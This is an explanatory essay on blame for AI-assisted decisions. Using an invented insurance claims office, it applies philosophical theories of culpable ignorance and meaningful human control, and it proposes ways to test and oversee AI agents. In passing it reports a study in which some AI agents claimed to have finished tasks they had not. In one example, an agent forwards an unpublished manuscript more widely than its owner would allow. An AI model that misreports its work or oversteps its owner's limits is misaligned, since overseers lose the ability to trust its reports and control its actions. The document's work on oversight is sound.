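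Zimmerman and Levy think that people seldom knowingly do wrong in a way that leaves them ignorant. Rosen argues that observers can rarely tell whether someone has done so. Someone may judge on Monday that a staff cut is wrong and by Friday have persuaded himself that it is reasonable. To an observer, he looks the same as someone who makes the cut while still believing it is wrong, but only the second person meets the standard in step 4. Rosen also applies the argument to people who know an act is morally wrong but think self-interest can outweigh morality, so it could excuse a director who admits that claimants will suffer but sincerely believes that his own bonus matters more.

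### Replies to the regress argument

Step 2 looks for what Holly Smith's 1983 article on culpable ignorance called a benighting act, in which a person fails to improve their knowledge, or makes it worse, and so later does wrong without realizing it. Examples include skipping a training session and switching off a weekly error report. Most philosophers think that if the benighting act was blameworthy, the ignorance it caused does not fully excuse the later act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Smith's later work and W. D. Ross among the exceptions. On Ross's view, the officer could be to blame for missing the session but not for the denial. An employer who adopted this view would treat everyone who missed the session alike, whether or not a bad decision followed.

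William FitzPatrick accepts that blame for an ignorant act depends on blame for the ignorance, but denies that blame for the ignorance requires knowing wrongdoing. He describes Mr. Potter, a powerful businessman who thinks his ruthless practices are permissible. FitzPatrick says Potter is to blame for his ignorance if he could reasonably have been expected to overcome it, given his abilities and opportunities, and failed to because of vices such as arrogance, laziness or incuriosity. Levy objects that it is unreasonable to expect Potter to question himself when he sees no reason to. FitzPatrick answers that blame can then be traced to the choices that formed Potter's character. His critics can ask whether Potter knew that those choices were wrong, which restarts the regress.

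Sher and the other capacitarians reject step 1, since they blame people directly for what they could and should have noticed. Clarke adds that the ignorance only needs to fall below a reasonable standard, and that the person need not be to blame for it. Rudy-Hiller has since narrowed his view and now requires that the person was aware of the risk of failing to notice. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with Frank, who learns that his guests are gluten-free, changes his cooking plans, gets caught up in hosting and forgets that the stove is on. Rudy-Hiller would excuse him because he had no particular reason to expect to forget. An officer who overlooks an error could make a similar excuse, but less easily once she has read that the officers missed 42 of 50 planted errors.

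Other philosophers still require awareness but make the requirement easier to meet. Alexander Guerrero, Dana Nelkin and Samuel Rickless think knowingly taking a moral risk can be enough for blame. Philip Robichaud describes a driver who believes it would be good to check the brake lights but does not believe it is obligatory. If the lights fail and someone dies, the driver can be to blame. Levy replies that when the reasons on each side are this evenly balanced, trivial factors settle what a person does.

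Awareness of a serious risk seems the most reasonable place to end the search. Step 4 would excuse many drunk drivers, because a drinker ordering a fourth beer seldom consciously thinks that he is doing wrong. This is a strong reason to reject it. Requiring awareness of risk still protects people who had no warning. It also suits organizations, because warnings often leave a record and private convictions do not.

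### Vargas's objection

Even someone who knowingly made a bad choice may have had no idea where it would lead. Vargas (2005), in *The Trouble with Tracing*, argues that in many cases where tracing seems to explain someone's responsibility, the person could not have foreseen the later outcome. One of his cases is Jeff the Jerk, a middle manager who is rude and insensitive when he has to tell long-serving employees that they are losing their jobs. At 15, Jeff noticed that the boys who attracted girls were jerks and set out to imitate them, and within a school year he had become a jerk himself.

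Jeff seems to be responsible for how he treats the employees. But if he is now so insensitive that he lacks the control blame requires, tracing would lead back to his decision at 15, and no 15-year-old could have foreseen laying people off in middle age. Vargas concludes that philosophers must give up tracing, revise the knowledge condition or accept that people are responsible less often than we suppose.

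Fischer and Tognazzini doubt that Jeff has really lost control, since we normally assume that jerks can behave better. But even if he has, they argue, he only needed to foresee the kind of harm to be responsible for it. At 15 he could not have known that he would fire these employees on this day, or even that he would fire anyone, just as someone who gets drunk does not know exactly what he will do later. But he could have known that becoming a jerk would lead him to treat some people badly.

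It is hard to decide how broadly the foreseen outcome may be described. If foreseeing that "something bad" might happen is enough, nearly every choice qualifies. In a claims office, "some claimants will be unhappy" is too broad, because it is true no matter how many officers work there. "Wrong denials will go out that nobody has read" is specific enough to give the director a reason to act.

In *Tracing and the Epistemic Condition on Moral Responsibility*, Timpe tries to solve the problem by revising the knowledge condition. On his account, a person can be responsible for a later act if they freely did something earlier that led to it, reasonably believing both that it might do so and that the later act would be wrong. They need not have had these beliefs consciously in mind. Someone who lacked either belief can still be responsible if their ignorance was culpable. Timpe suggests that ignorance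 may be culpable only if most people in similar circumstances would have known, which resembles the standard of what most competent officers would notice.

How likely the harm must be depends on how serious it is. Timpe compares two jugglers in a busy train station who are equally likely to drop something. One juggles watches borrowed from passersby, and the other juggles glass vials of mustard gas. The second should think much harder about the risk. Similarly, a one-in-a-hundred chance of wrongly denying a claim calls for more caution when the claim is for a roof than when it is for a suitcase.

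Timpe also thinks ignorance is no excuse for people who would have acted the same way even if they had known the truth. In an example he adapts from Aquinas, a man who plans to murder his enemy shoots at what he takes to be a deer and kills the enemy by accident. His ignorance does not excuse him, because he would have shot even if he had known who it was. By the same reasoning, a director who never read a warning but would have ignored it anyway cannot use ignorance as an excuse. This is the hardest part of the account to apply fairly, because investigators would have to establish what someone would have done. The best evidence is probably what the director did after learning of the problem.

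Shabo thinks these answers work for Jeff because Jeff made a decision. Shabo also imagines Greg, who gradually picks up his classmates' contempt for less popular children without ever deciding to. Years later, unable to see why the workers' interests matter, Greg recommends deep job cuts to get a slightly larger bonus. Shabo considers twelve moments in Greg's life and finds none at which the risk should have been obvious to Greg. He suggests that people may sometimes be responsible for the cumulative effect of their choices even though they could not have foreseen it at any particular time.

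Organizations can drift in the same way. If the invented office had lost seven officers one by one because nobody replaced those who left, perhaps no single decision would have looked dangerous. Shabo's suggestion would let an investigator blame whoever was in charge throughout, but it would also remove the main protection against hindsight. It is safer to treat each decision not to replace someone as a separate choice, and to ask when the staffing figures first showed that files were going unread.

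### A dated record of choices

In the earlier example of the family whose valid claim the invented office denied, suppose the date the system misread was handwritten. The tester works backward from the denial and builds this record.

| Date | Choice in the invented office | What the documents show |
|---|---|---|
| 12 January | The previous claims manager warns the operations director about a planned staff cut | An email explaining that five officers can properly read only 175 of the 300 recommended denials a day, and the director's reply |
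| 2 February | The director cuts the number of officers from twelve to five | The signed decision and the options the director considered |
| 3 April | The new claims manager accepts the post | A signed handover note giving the staffing and the number of unread denials |
| 9 June | An officer skips a one-hour session on handwritten dates | The invitation, the attendance list and that day's queue |
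| 18 November | The same officer confirms the family's denial without opening the file | The event log |

The session taught officers to open files with handwritten dates first, and the claims list marks these files. The officer missed the session, so on 18 November she did not know this. She also had more files than she could read, so she probably fails the knowledge test for this denial. Whether she is to blame for missing the session depends partly on the invitation. If it said that the system misreads handwritten dates and that people had lost valid claims as a result, she could have foreseen this kind of harm. If it was titled "system refresher," she probably could not. Her workload matters too, because each hour in training meant seven fewer files read. If her supervisor expected her to clear the queue first, the choices to examine are the supervisor's and those about staffing.

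The manager's acceptance of the post is a weak basis for blame. If they had refused, someone else would have taken the job and there would still have been five officers. Timpe's condition requires the earlier choice to have led to the outcome, and accepting the post did not lead to the denial. The signed note still matters because it shows that the manager knew from 3 April that many denials went unread. Any blame must rest on what the manager did with that knowledge. For example, between June and November they could have checked the attendance list and arranged another session for the officer.

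The director's choice is the closest to Dan's. Clicking through the recommended payments and properly reading all 300 recommended denials takes 3,100 minutes a day. Twelve officers have 5,040 minutes, and eight would have 3,360. The director could have cut four posts without leaving any recommended denials unread, but cut seven after being warned of the result.

It is harder to prove that the cut caused this denial. With twelve officers, someone would have had time to open the file but might still have missed the error, since officers caught only 67% of the planted errors in the files they opened. The five officers opened only 12 of the 50 planted files, although they had time for about 29, so staffing does not explain every unread file. The director is more clearly to blame for creating the risk that wrong denials would go unread than for this particular denial.

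| View | The officer | The manager | The director |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zimmerman and Rosen: only knowing wrongdoing | If she believed it was wrong to miss the session | If they believed it was wrong not to follow up | If they believed the cut was wrong, all things considered |
| FitzPatrick: ignorance that comes from a vice | If laziness kept her away, but not if her workload did | If they were too incurious to check who attended | If they dismissed the warning out of arrogance |
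| Sher and Clarke: the capacity to notice | For the denial, if she could have noticed the error that day, which is doubtful | For not noticing that she had missed the session | For overlooking the danger, even if the warning had slipped their mind |
| Fischer and Tognazzini and Timpe: a free choice that led to a foreseeable kind of harm | For the denial, if the invitation explained the risk and attending would have prevented it | For the denial, if following up would have prevented it | For wrong denials that went unread because of the cut |
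| Khoury: no blame for consequences | For carelessness about the session | For carelessness in not following up | For a reckless cut, whatever happened afterward |

On the strictest view, nobody in this office might be to blame, since the director may have sincerely believed that the savings justified the cut. The written warning doesn't rule this out, because it proves only that the director knew the risk. The other views give at least some grounds for blaming the director, though on FitzPatrick's view this depends on why the director ignored the warning.

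### How a written record can mislead

A warning looks more significant after something has gone wrong. If the director received 60 warnings about staffing that year and no harm followed most of them, it is less obvious that this one should have stood out, so the tester should read the others too. Some employees also write warnings mainly to protect themselves, in terms too general to act on. The January email is strong evidence because it gives a number, a mechanism and a likely harm.

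Proving that someone sent a warning also doesn't prove that anyone read it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Daniel Miller's argument that a person can be blameless for failing to foresee something foreseeable. It is therefore inconsistent to say both that blameless ignorance excuses people and that they are to blame for every foreseeable consequence. If the warning had been on page 212 of a board pack that arrived an hour before the meeting, the harm would have been foreseeable in principle, but the director might have had an excuse for not foreseeing it. The director's reply to the email rules out this excuse.

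The record will also be more complete for junior staff than for directors. Training systems log every session an officer misses, whereas directors often make decisions in conversations that nobody writes down. An investigator who relies only on documents will therefore find more faults among junior staff. Interviews, budget drafts and calendar entries can help correct this, and missing minutes are worth asking about if the organization would normally keep them.

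### A manager under threat of dismissal

In the example so far, the new manager applied for the post. Suppose instead that in March the director told a team leader to become claims manager or lose their job, and the team leader agreed. Timpe's condition requires the earlier choice to be free, so it seems to matter whether the team leader agreed freely.

The team leader's choice was probably free in the sense these philosophers use. Timpe says that an agent acts freely if he has the control that moral responsibility requires. Fischer and Tognazzini count an action as free if the person has guidance control, though they say their argument also works if freedom means the ability to do otherwise. The team leader weighed the threat and could have refused, so the choice meets both standards. Unlike extreme intoxication, a threat usually leaves a person's judgment intact.

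The manager may therefore be responsible for accepting the post but still have a good defence. Taking a job to avoid dismissal is not normally wrong, so there is no earlier fault to base blame on. The office also cannot justify withholding the £3,000 bonus by saying the manager accepted the terms, because agreement under threat is not free consent.

If the director also threatened to dismiss the manager for bringing up staffing again, the manager has much the same excuse for staying silent as an officer who would lose her job for approving a claim. But the threat does not excuse everything the manager did afterward, such as failing to arrange another training session, which would not have carried that risk. The threat also belongs in the dated record as one of the director's choices, because it made people less likely to report the problem.

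Few people put such threats in writing, so the tester should find out what happened to others who refused a post or complained. In the invented office, the tester should start with the previous claims manager, who sent the warning in January and had left by April.

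## Test whether the system answers to the right people's reasons

The tests so far apply to one person at a time. But in the invented claims office, people and software produce decisions together, and they can keep denying claims for reasons that nobody in the office still accepts. A group of philosophers and engineers, many of them at Delft University of Technology, has tried to define when such a combination is under human control.

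### From weapons to offices

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, which, once switched on, choose and attack targets without further human intervention. From 2013 the British organization Article 36 circulated papers arguing that international law should require such control over individual attacks. Abbink, Amoroso and colleagues (2024), in *Introduction to meaningful human control of artificially intelligent systems*, trace the idea to two premises: that letting machines use force with no human control is ethically and legally problematic, and that some kinds of control are too weak to count. Someone who presses "fire" whenever a computer prompts them, without understanding the situation, does not really control the attack. Many governments liked the phrase, partly because it spared them from defining "autonomy", but it did not specify what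 control required.

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) set out to define meaningful human control in order to prevent responsibility gaps. These are harms for which it seems someone should be responsible although no one meets the conditions for responsibility. They began with guidance control, Fischer and Ravizza's standard for individuals, and treated the machine as part of the process through which people decide and act. If a commander attacks with a drone, the process that has to respond to reasons includes the drone's software.

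The two parts of guidance control then become two conditions on the whole system, both of them necessary:

- **Tracking.** The system must be "demonstrably and verifiably" responsive to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, however many devices, models or layers of organization stand between people and the effects.
- **Tracing.** At least one person who helps design, program, operate or deploy the system must (a) understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects its use may have, and (b) understand, or be in a position to understand, that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects because of their role.

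The name "tracing" comes from the argument about the drunk driver, but here the search runs across everyone involved with the system instead of back through one person's past. The words "in a position to understand" make the condition easier to meet, so a manager who has the documentation but never opens it could pass. That is reasonable for deciding whom to blame but less reassuring for preventing harm, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also want people in the chain who are able and motivated to prevent it.

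### Tracking as a counterfactual test

The idea of tracking comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, which holds that you know something only if you would believe it if it were true and would not believe it if it were false. Suppose you are watching a Wimbledon final, leave the room, and come back to see Federer win. In fact, rain has stopped play and the BBC is showing last year's final, which Federer won. He later wins this year's too. Your belief that he is the champion is true and well grounded, but for Nozick it isn't knowledge, because you would have believed it even if he had lost.

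Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply the same test to machines. They describe an image classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies almost perfectly, but did so by detecting snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf photographs. It would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. Good results on ordinary cases therefore do not show that a system tracks the right thing. A tester has to change the relevant feature and leave the rest alone, then hold that feature fixed and change the others.

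The test varies the facts and the relevant people's reasons. If the facts change in a way that matters morally, the system should register it. If the reasons change, its behavior should change to match. A claims system could do well on the first and badly on the second, for example by reading every date correctly while applying a rule the office abandoned last year. Tracking need not be perfect, but somebody has to decide how much is enough for the purpose.

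### Near and distant reasons

An action usually has several reasons behind it. A driver turns right to leave the motorway, leaves the motorway to get home, and wants to be home early so that she works well tomorrow. *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness* (Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, 2019) arranges such reasons on a scale by how closely they influence what the system does. Near reasons are simple and usually close in time to the action. Distant reasons, such as plans, company policies and social norms, work through nearer ones. Only the order matters, so the intention of someone on Earth to steer a Mars rover away from a crater is a near reason even though the signal takes about 14 minutes to arrive.

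Mecacci and Santoni de Sio developed the scale for dual-mode vehicles, which a person can either drive or supervise while software drives. In 2016 a Tesla Model S in "autopilot" mode failed to recognize a lorry crossing its path and hit it, killing the Tesla's driver. The car responded well to his nearest reasons, since it would have braked if he had pressed the pedal. It responded much worse to his intention to arrive safely. Its sensors missed the lorry, and it was not designed to act when he stopped supervising, for instance by slowing down and stopping in the emergency lane after he ignored its warnings. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio conclude that more automation can mean more human control, provided it makes the system more responsive to the right reasons.

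The invented office resembles this car. A working override button makes the system responsive to an officer's near reason to pay one claim. But the office's distant reason, that people with valid claims should get their money, has an effect only when an officer happens to open the file.

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio suggest, as an example, that when near and distant reasons conflict, the system could follow the nearest reason that does not conflict with a more distant one. In one of their stories, John wants to drive past a road accident and go home, but his car pulls over because the duty to help victims is a more distant reason than his plans. They present this as one policy among several and do not advocate such cars.

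But distance is a poor guide to importance in an office. Suppose the operations director wants to keep payments within budget and an officer sees that a claim is valid. The budget is the more distant reason, so under this rule it would take priority whenever the two conflicted. The scale is useful for listing reasons and the people who hold them, but someone still has to decide which reasons should take priority.

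### Whose reasons count

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require only that the reasons belong to humans. A system can be under meaningful human control without following its operator, if it sufficiently tracks the relevant reasons of designers, legislators or policymakers. A self-driving car, for example, should follow the traffic laws rather than one driver's peculiar interpretation of them. A system can also do wrong while under meaningful human control. In one example, a commander knowingly uses a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war because she wants the military advantage. They say this system meets both conditions, and the commander is plainly to blame.

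Before running a test, it helps to write down whose reasons the system should follow and what change would show whether it does.

| Person in the invented office | Reason | Distance | Change that tests it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims officer | This photograph shows that the claim is valid | Near | Reverse one recommendation and follow it through to payment |
| Claims manager | People in hardship should not lose a claim for reporting it late | Further away | Change the hardship rule |
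| Operations director | Payments should stay within budget | Distant | Change the budget and see whether anyone moves the denial threshold |
| Policyholders | The office promised to pay valid claims | Distant | Submit claims that reviewers agree are valid |

If recommendations change when the budget changes but not when the hardship rule changes, somebody controls the system, but probably not the claims manager named on the chart.

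### Veluwenkamp's two objections

Veluwenkamp (2022) argues that earlier work on meaningful human control confused two meanings of "reason." A motivating reason is the reason someone acts on. On Donald Davidson's account, it is a mental state, a desire paired with a belief about how to satisfy it. A normative reason is a consideration that really counts in favor of the action, and most philosophers take such reasons to be facts. For example, Alida takes an umbrella to work because she believes it will rain and wants to stay dry. If it isn't going to rain, she has a motivating reason to take it but no normative one.

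Mecacci and Santoni de Sio describe the reasons on their scale as intentions, plans and norms, which are closer to motivating reasons than to normative ones. Veluwenkamp thinks a system should track normative reasons instead. He draws on the theories of individual responsibility that make meaningful human control appealing. People with irresistible addictions always have motivating reasons, since they want the drug and believe it will give them a high, but they lack control because they cannot respond to the good reasons they have to stop. Responding to motivating reasons is therefore not enough for control, and a system that carried out its users' mistaken intentions would fail to provide the kind of control that matters.

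Some philosophers reject the distinction in this form because they hold that normative reasons always depend on a person's motivations. Veluwenkamp replies that this makes it hard to explain why a thoroughly bad person has reason to improve. His view also seems to give a different verdict on the commander, because her system tracks what she wants but ignores the normative reasons not to attack unlawfully. The same would be true of a claims system that followed a director's secret wish to deny as many valid claims as possible.

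The argument is persuasive for a tester because it prevents an organization from passing the test by pointing to whatever its managers happen to want. But it creates a problem, which is Veluwenkamp's second point. Supporters of the theory expect tracking to help show who is responsible, namely the people whose reasons the system follows. Some normative reasons, however, belong to everyone. If I should visit my mother because she is my mother, that is a reason for me in particular, which philosophers call agent-relative. If I should visit her because it would produce happiness, anyone whose visit could produce as much happiness has the same kind of reason, which is called agent-neutral. Classical utilitarians think all moral reasons are agent-neutral. If they are right, no moral reason belongs to the operator but not the designer, so finding out which reasons a system tracks will not show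 who is responsible.

In the invented office, a valid claim gives the officer, the manager, the director and the vendor the same reason to pay it. Even if the system responds perfectly to whether claims are valid, we cannot tell from this who should answer for its mistakes.

Veluwenkamp sees three responses to this problem. Defenders of the theory can deny that reasons are agent-neutral, which would conflict with many moral theories. They can return to motivating reasons, which always belong to someone, but then they need a new justification for the theory. Or they can stop using tracking to assign responsibility and use tracing instead, the option he finds most plausible.

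A role chart might solve the problem by creating agent-relative reasons. For example, a manager who has agreed to review hardship cases has a reason to review them that the vendor does not have. But a utilitarian would reply that the agreement matters only because of its good effects, which brings the difficulty back. Veluwenkamp's third option avoids this dispute. Under that option, tracking shows whether the system does what it should, and tracing shows whether anyone is in a position to answer for it.

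### Changing a hardship rule

Suppose the invented office denies claims reported more than 30 days after the damage, but a hardship rule makes an exception for anyone who was in hospital during that time. The claims manager is in charge of the rule. The tester runs 40 old claims that were late but otherwise valid through a copy of the system, so that no letters go out. The AI recommends denying all 40.

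The tester first resubmits the same files unchanged, because some AI systems give different answers to identical inputs. All 40 come back as denials. Then the tester makes one change at a time, starting from the original files each time.

| Change in the invented office | Should switch to payment | Did switch |
|---|---|---|
| Add a letter showing a hospital stay during the 30 days | 40 | 36 |
| Add a notice about hospital parking charges | 0 | 9 |
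| Add a letter showing that the claimant was caring for a dying relative, under the old rule | 0 | 0 |
| Keep that letter and extend the hardship rule to carers | 40 | 0 |

The first result suggests that the system registers most hospital stays. The second casts doubt on this, because nine recommendations changed in response to a parking notice. The model may be reacting partly to the hospital's letterhead, much as the image classifier reacted to snow. Without the parking notice, the tester would have overestimated the system.

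The last row bears on the manager's reasons. The manager changed the policy and emailed the officers, but nobody updated the model, which learned from decisions made under the old rule. Its recommendations are now wrong, though they were correct last month and the facts in the files haven't changed.

The officers are also part of the system, and they have read the email. If they catch these errors as often as they caught the planted ones, 16% of the time, they will pay about 6 of the 40 carers and deny the other 34. A policy that works through well-informed officers can satisfy the tracking condition even when the software never changes, so the office as a whole should be judged by these final decisions, which mostly do not satisfy it.

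After the model owner updates the system, the tester should resubmit the 40 original files as well as the carers' letters. If the update simply made the AI more generous, the AI would also recommend paying late claimants who had no hardship, and its 40 correct results for the carers would be misleading. Passing this test would show little about other rules, so it makes sense to begin with the rules that could hurt claimants most. The same approach works for instructions that people give AI agents in advance.

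If changing the rule has no effect on recommendations and the manager cannot change the model, the manager has less control over these denials than their role suggests. But if they receive the test results and do nothing, they can no longer say they thought the rule was working.

### One person who understands both

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven insist that one person must satisfy both parts of the tracing condition at the same time. They imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that its use is the commanders' responsibility, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon because they lack training or experience. There is a responsibility gap because neither group both understands the weapon's limits and accepts responsibility for its use.

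Mecacci and Santoni de Sio describe a similar split with cars. Manufacturers may know the limits of their systems and of drivers' attention, but pass responsibility to drivers through terms and conditions. Drivers accept it without knowing what the car cannot do. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* (Santoni de Sio, Mecacci and colleagues, 2022) reports a focus group of 11 Dutch driving examiners, who complained that nobody was, or felt, responsible for making sure that drivers understood the assistance systems in their cars.

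In the invented office, the vendor's engineers know that the model often misreads handwritten dates, but they think checking is the insurer's job. The claims manager, who signs the replies to complaints, knows that claimants will hold the manager responsible, but has seen only the vendor's 97% figure and expects few errors. The chart looks complete because the manager has an A, but neither the manager nor the engineers meet the tracing condition.

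A tester can look for this by checking the two parts separately for each person. For the first, setting a task is better than asking whether they understand the system. For example, the tester can give them 20 old files and ask which ones the AI is likely to get wrong, and why. For the second, the tester can describe a wrong denial and ask who should answer to the claimant, and for what. Emails about earlier complaints are also useful, because people in an interview may give the answer they think the tester wants. A signed statement accepting responsibility is weak evidence for the second part and no evidence for the first.

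It is less clear whether a team can meet the condition together. The 2018 definition requires at least one individual, while Mecacci and Santoni de Sio refer in passing to the same person or group of persons. Suppose the manager and an engineer meet every week to go through the model's errors. The manager would soon be able to understand the system, which would satisfy the stricter, individual requirement anyway. If the two never meet, calling them a team does not change whether the condition is met.

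### Attempts to score control

Simeon Calvert and colleagues devised a way to score the tracing condition for automated vehicles. As Santoni de Sio and colleagues describe it, assessors rate four aspects from 0 to 5: how far operational control is exercised, how far a human is involved, how well that person can understand and use the system, and how well they can understand their moral responsibility for it. For each aspect, assessors take the highest score that anyone achieves. They then work down the list, carrying forward the lowest score so far, so the final score is that of the weakest aspect.

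In a case study of a dual-mode vehicle, the first two aspects scored 5 and 4 out of 5, but the two concerning understanding scored 2 each, so the final score was 2. The vehicle had plenty of operational control, but the people involved understood too little about how it worked or what they were responsible for. This matches the worry about role charts, where it is easier to show that someone is involved than that they understand.

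Taking the best score for each aspect can hide the very gap that tracing is meant to find, because the scores may come from different people. Suppose a tester scores understanding in the invented office like this:

| Person in the invented office | Understands the system | Understands their responsibility | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's engineer | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Claims manager | 1 | 5 | 1 |
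| Model owner | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Claims officer | 1 | 3 | 1 |

The best score in each of the first two columns is 5. If operational control scores 5 and human involvement 4, the method gives the office a final score of 4. But the model owner, who comes closest to meeting both parts, gets only 2. It is safer to take the lower of each person's two scores first, then the highest of those, because the requirement is that one person understand both.

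The numbers also depend on who gives them. An engineer and a claimant may disagree about whether the manager's understanding deserves a 2 or a 4, and the scale gives no way to tell who is right. Other researchers have tried to reduce this dependence by breaking the system into smaller parts. Calvert, Heikoop and colleagues (2019) developed a way to do this in *A human centric framework for the analysis of automated driving systems*, and later work simulated an automated vehicle learning to overtake a cyclist while balancing safety against arriving on time. Santoni de Sio and colleagues acknowledge that some influences, such as society's values, could not yet be put into equations, and that others needed assumptions.

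Measures built for vehicles do not transfer easily to offices. Calvert (2025) finds the existing frameworks for weapons and vehicles too specific to their fields and proposes a general one in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*. Suryana's (2026) Delft dissertation, *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*, is an example of continuing research on vehicles.

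In *Meaningful human control*, Luciano Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2023) list four properties that designers can aim for. First, the system has explicit limits on the morally significant situations in which it may operate, and it stays within them. Second, the people and the AI have suitable and compatible representations of each other and of the task. Third, each person's responsibility matches their ability and authority to control the system. Fourth, the AI's actions are explicitly linked to the actions of people who are aware of their moral responsibility.

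The third property is the most useful for reading a role chart, because a tester can compare the three things side by side. In the earlier example, the claims manager was accountable for all 285 denials a day, but could reverse them only up to £5,000 and reopened only 2. Responsibility has no unit, so nobody can calculate exactly how much authority would match it, but a mismatch this large is clear without a calculation.

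Even a perfect score would not settle the main moral decisions. Santoni de Sio and colleagues say their theory does not determine whose reasons a system should follow, or how much control a person needs before it is fair to hold them responsible. An office could therefore score well on tracing while its system followed the wrong policy. Someone has to defend the choice of policy to the people it affects, and the tester should record, along with the scores, who made that choice.

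## Test the person who answers for AI agents

An AI agent pursues a goal by taking actions itself, such as sending emails, booking meetings or searching websites, without asking permission at each step. A role chart names an owner for the agent, but the owner approves almost none of these actions. The tests for control and knowledge apply to one decision at a time, but an agent can do harm even when a reviewer would call none of its individual decisions wrong.

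### Harm in a pattern of small actions

Baum and colleagues give the example of a secretary agent. The head of a research group lets an AI agent manage her professional correspondence. It sorts messages, drafts replies, schedules meetings and declines minor requests, handling dozens of items an hour. Each refusal is defensible, because the slot was taken or the topic was peripheral. But students tend to ask at short notice, when journalists and collaborators have already filled the calendar, so over a week the refusals fall disproportionately on students who need supervision. The agent also forwards an unpublished manuscript to half a dozen correspondents. There is a reason each time, but the confidential work ends up circulating more widely than she would have allowed.

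She could have reversed any of these refusals, but reviewing them one at a time would have given her no reason to. Approving every action in advance would use up the time she hoped to save.

Suppose the invented claims office uses an agent to collect missing documents. The agent handles 80 claims a day and takes about 30 small actions on each, such as sending a reminder or setting a deadline. Approving all 2,400 actions at a minute each would take longer than the 2,100 minutes the five officers together have in a day. If a claimant does not reply within 14 days, the agent closes the file. In a month of 25 working days, it handles 2,000 claims, 200 of them from people in hospital. It closes 50 of those 200 files (25%) and 90 of the other 1,800 (5%).

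All 140 closures follow the rule. A reviewer who checks ten of them will find all ten correct, and an overall closure rate of 7% looks unremarkable. The problem appears only when someone compares claimants in hospital with everyone else, and people are unlikely to make that comparison unless they have already decided that illness matters. The owner therefore has to do much of the work of looking for such problems before the agent starts.

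### Instructions set in advance

Langer and colleagues report on a 2025 seminar at which the legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg asked how people could oversee more autonomous agents. Baum and colleagues answer that the owner should write down the conditions under which the agent may act, inspect what it did and revise the conditions. They call the written conditions a normative agenda.

The idea comes partly from older work on automation and management. The engineer Thomas Sheridan divided the job of supervising a machine into planning, teaching it, monitoring it, intervening, and learning from the result. Constant monitoring defeats the purpose of an agent, so more of the work has to go into planning and teaching beforehand and learning afterward. Managers of people also set goals and review results, but they can pass on unwritten expectations through training and conversation. Baum and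 colleagues think an owner cannot rely on this with an agent, so the distant reasons, such as a supervisor's commitment to her students, have to be explicit.

The instructions have four kinds of content. The entries below are illustrations.

| Content | Secretary agent | Document agent in the invented office |
|---|---|---|
| Purposes and their priority | Keep the calendar workable, with students ahead of interviews | Get the documents needed to pay valid claims |
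| Limits on actions, data and contacts | Do not forward unpublished manuscripts | Send reminders and set deadlines, but never reject a claim |
| Considerations for cases the rules do not settle | A supervisor owes her students time | People who are ill may reply late |
| Escalation triggers, which return a case to a person | Ask before refusing the same student twice | Pass a file to an officer before closing it if the claimant is in hospital |

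Escalation triggers restore individual review where it is most useful. In the invented office, this trigger would send the officers about two files a day, which would take 16 minutes to read. A vaguer trigger, such as "ask whenever in doubt," might send them half of the day's 80 claims. Reading those would take 320 minutes, and the other 40 files would still go unread.

Nobody can write complete instructions, because most reasons have exceptions. The head of the research group may want the agent to decline unsolicited media requests, but not one from a long-standing collaborator who is writing as a journalist. The first version of the instructions will miss such cases, and the owner finds them through inspection. Inspection can also reveal commitments the owner did not know they had left out, and it gives people affected by the agent a chance to object.

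How often the owner inspects also matters. On a typical day, the agent in the invented office closes 2 of the 8 files from claimants in hospital, which could easily be chance. In a week it closes 10 of 40, when the owner would expect 2 at the rate for other claimants. A weekly comparison would catch the problem while most of these claimants could still send their documents.

Baum and colleagues also use roles to answer Veluwenkamp's objection that reasons shared by everyone cannot show who is responsible. Everyone may have a reason to protect confidential work, but that reason enters these instructions because she belongs to an institution with a confidentiality policy. Her role therefore shows whose instructions they are. It does not show that she had enough control to deserve blame for what the agent did, and Baum and colleagues claim only that she must answer for it.

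### Three demands on the system

Written instructions are useless if the agent does not respond to them, so Baum and colleagues make three demands on the system.

**The owner can state the instructions as reasons.** A fixed rule such as "decline requests made less than 48 hours ahead" does not state its purpose, which is to protect time for other work, or show when that purpose should give way to a student in difficulty. Baum and colleagues think a system that reduces everything to such rules fails this demand even if it gets individual cases right. A tester can write a pair of cases in which the rule and the reason lead to different answers and see which one the agent follows.

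**The owner can inspect the record.** The system must keep enough information for the owner to compare its behavior with the instructions, both for single actions and across many. A large volume of machine-readable justifications does not count if nobody can read it. Part of the record should also come from a source other than the agent. Baum and colleagues cite a study in which researchers tried to make working agents fail, and some agents reported finishing tasks that they had not finished. In the invented office, the outgoing mail log is better evidence than the agent's summary that a reminder went out.

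**Revisions take effect.** A change must reach the running system reliably, and soon enough for the next inspection to test it. If the claims manager changes the deadline rule on the 1st but the change doesn't reach the agent until the 20th, an inspection on the 15th will examine the old behavior. Resubmitting old files, as in the test of the hardship rule, shows whether the change has taken effect.

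### Who answers for each failure

Baum and colleagues distinguish four failures by the stage at which they occur.

| Failure | Example with the secretary agent | Who answers |
|---|---|---|
| Specification: the instructions are incomplete or unsuitable | The owner never wrote that students take priority | Owner |
| Translation: the system does not turn the instructions into something the agent can use | The system reduces "students take priority" to a rule about emails with "thesis" in the subject line | Provider of the system |
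| Compliance: the agent acts against instructions it has received | The agent keeps declining students | Provider of the system |
| Inspection: nobody compares the record with the instructions | A week of refusals goes unread | Owner, or the provider if the system keeps no usable record |

To tell the failures apart, a tester can read the instructions as written, check what reached the running system, test whether changing the instructions changes the agent's behavior, and look up who opened the record. The "who answers" column still needs care. In the invented office, the claims manager extended the hardship rule to carers and nobody updated the model, which is a translation failure even though the vendor did nothing wrong. The model owner should answer for it if updates were their job. If the role chart gave nobody that job, the tester should ask whoever designed the chart.

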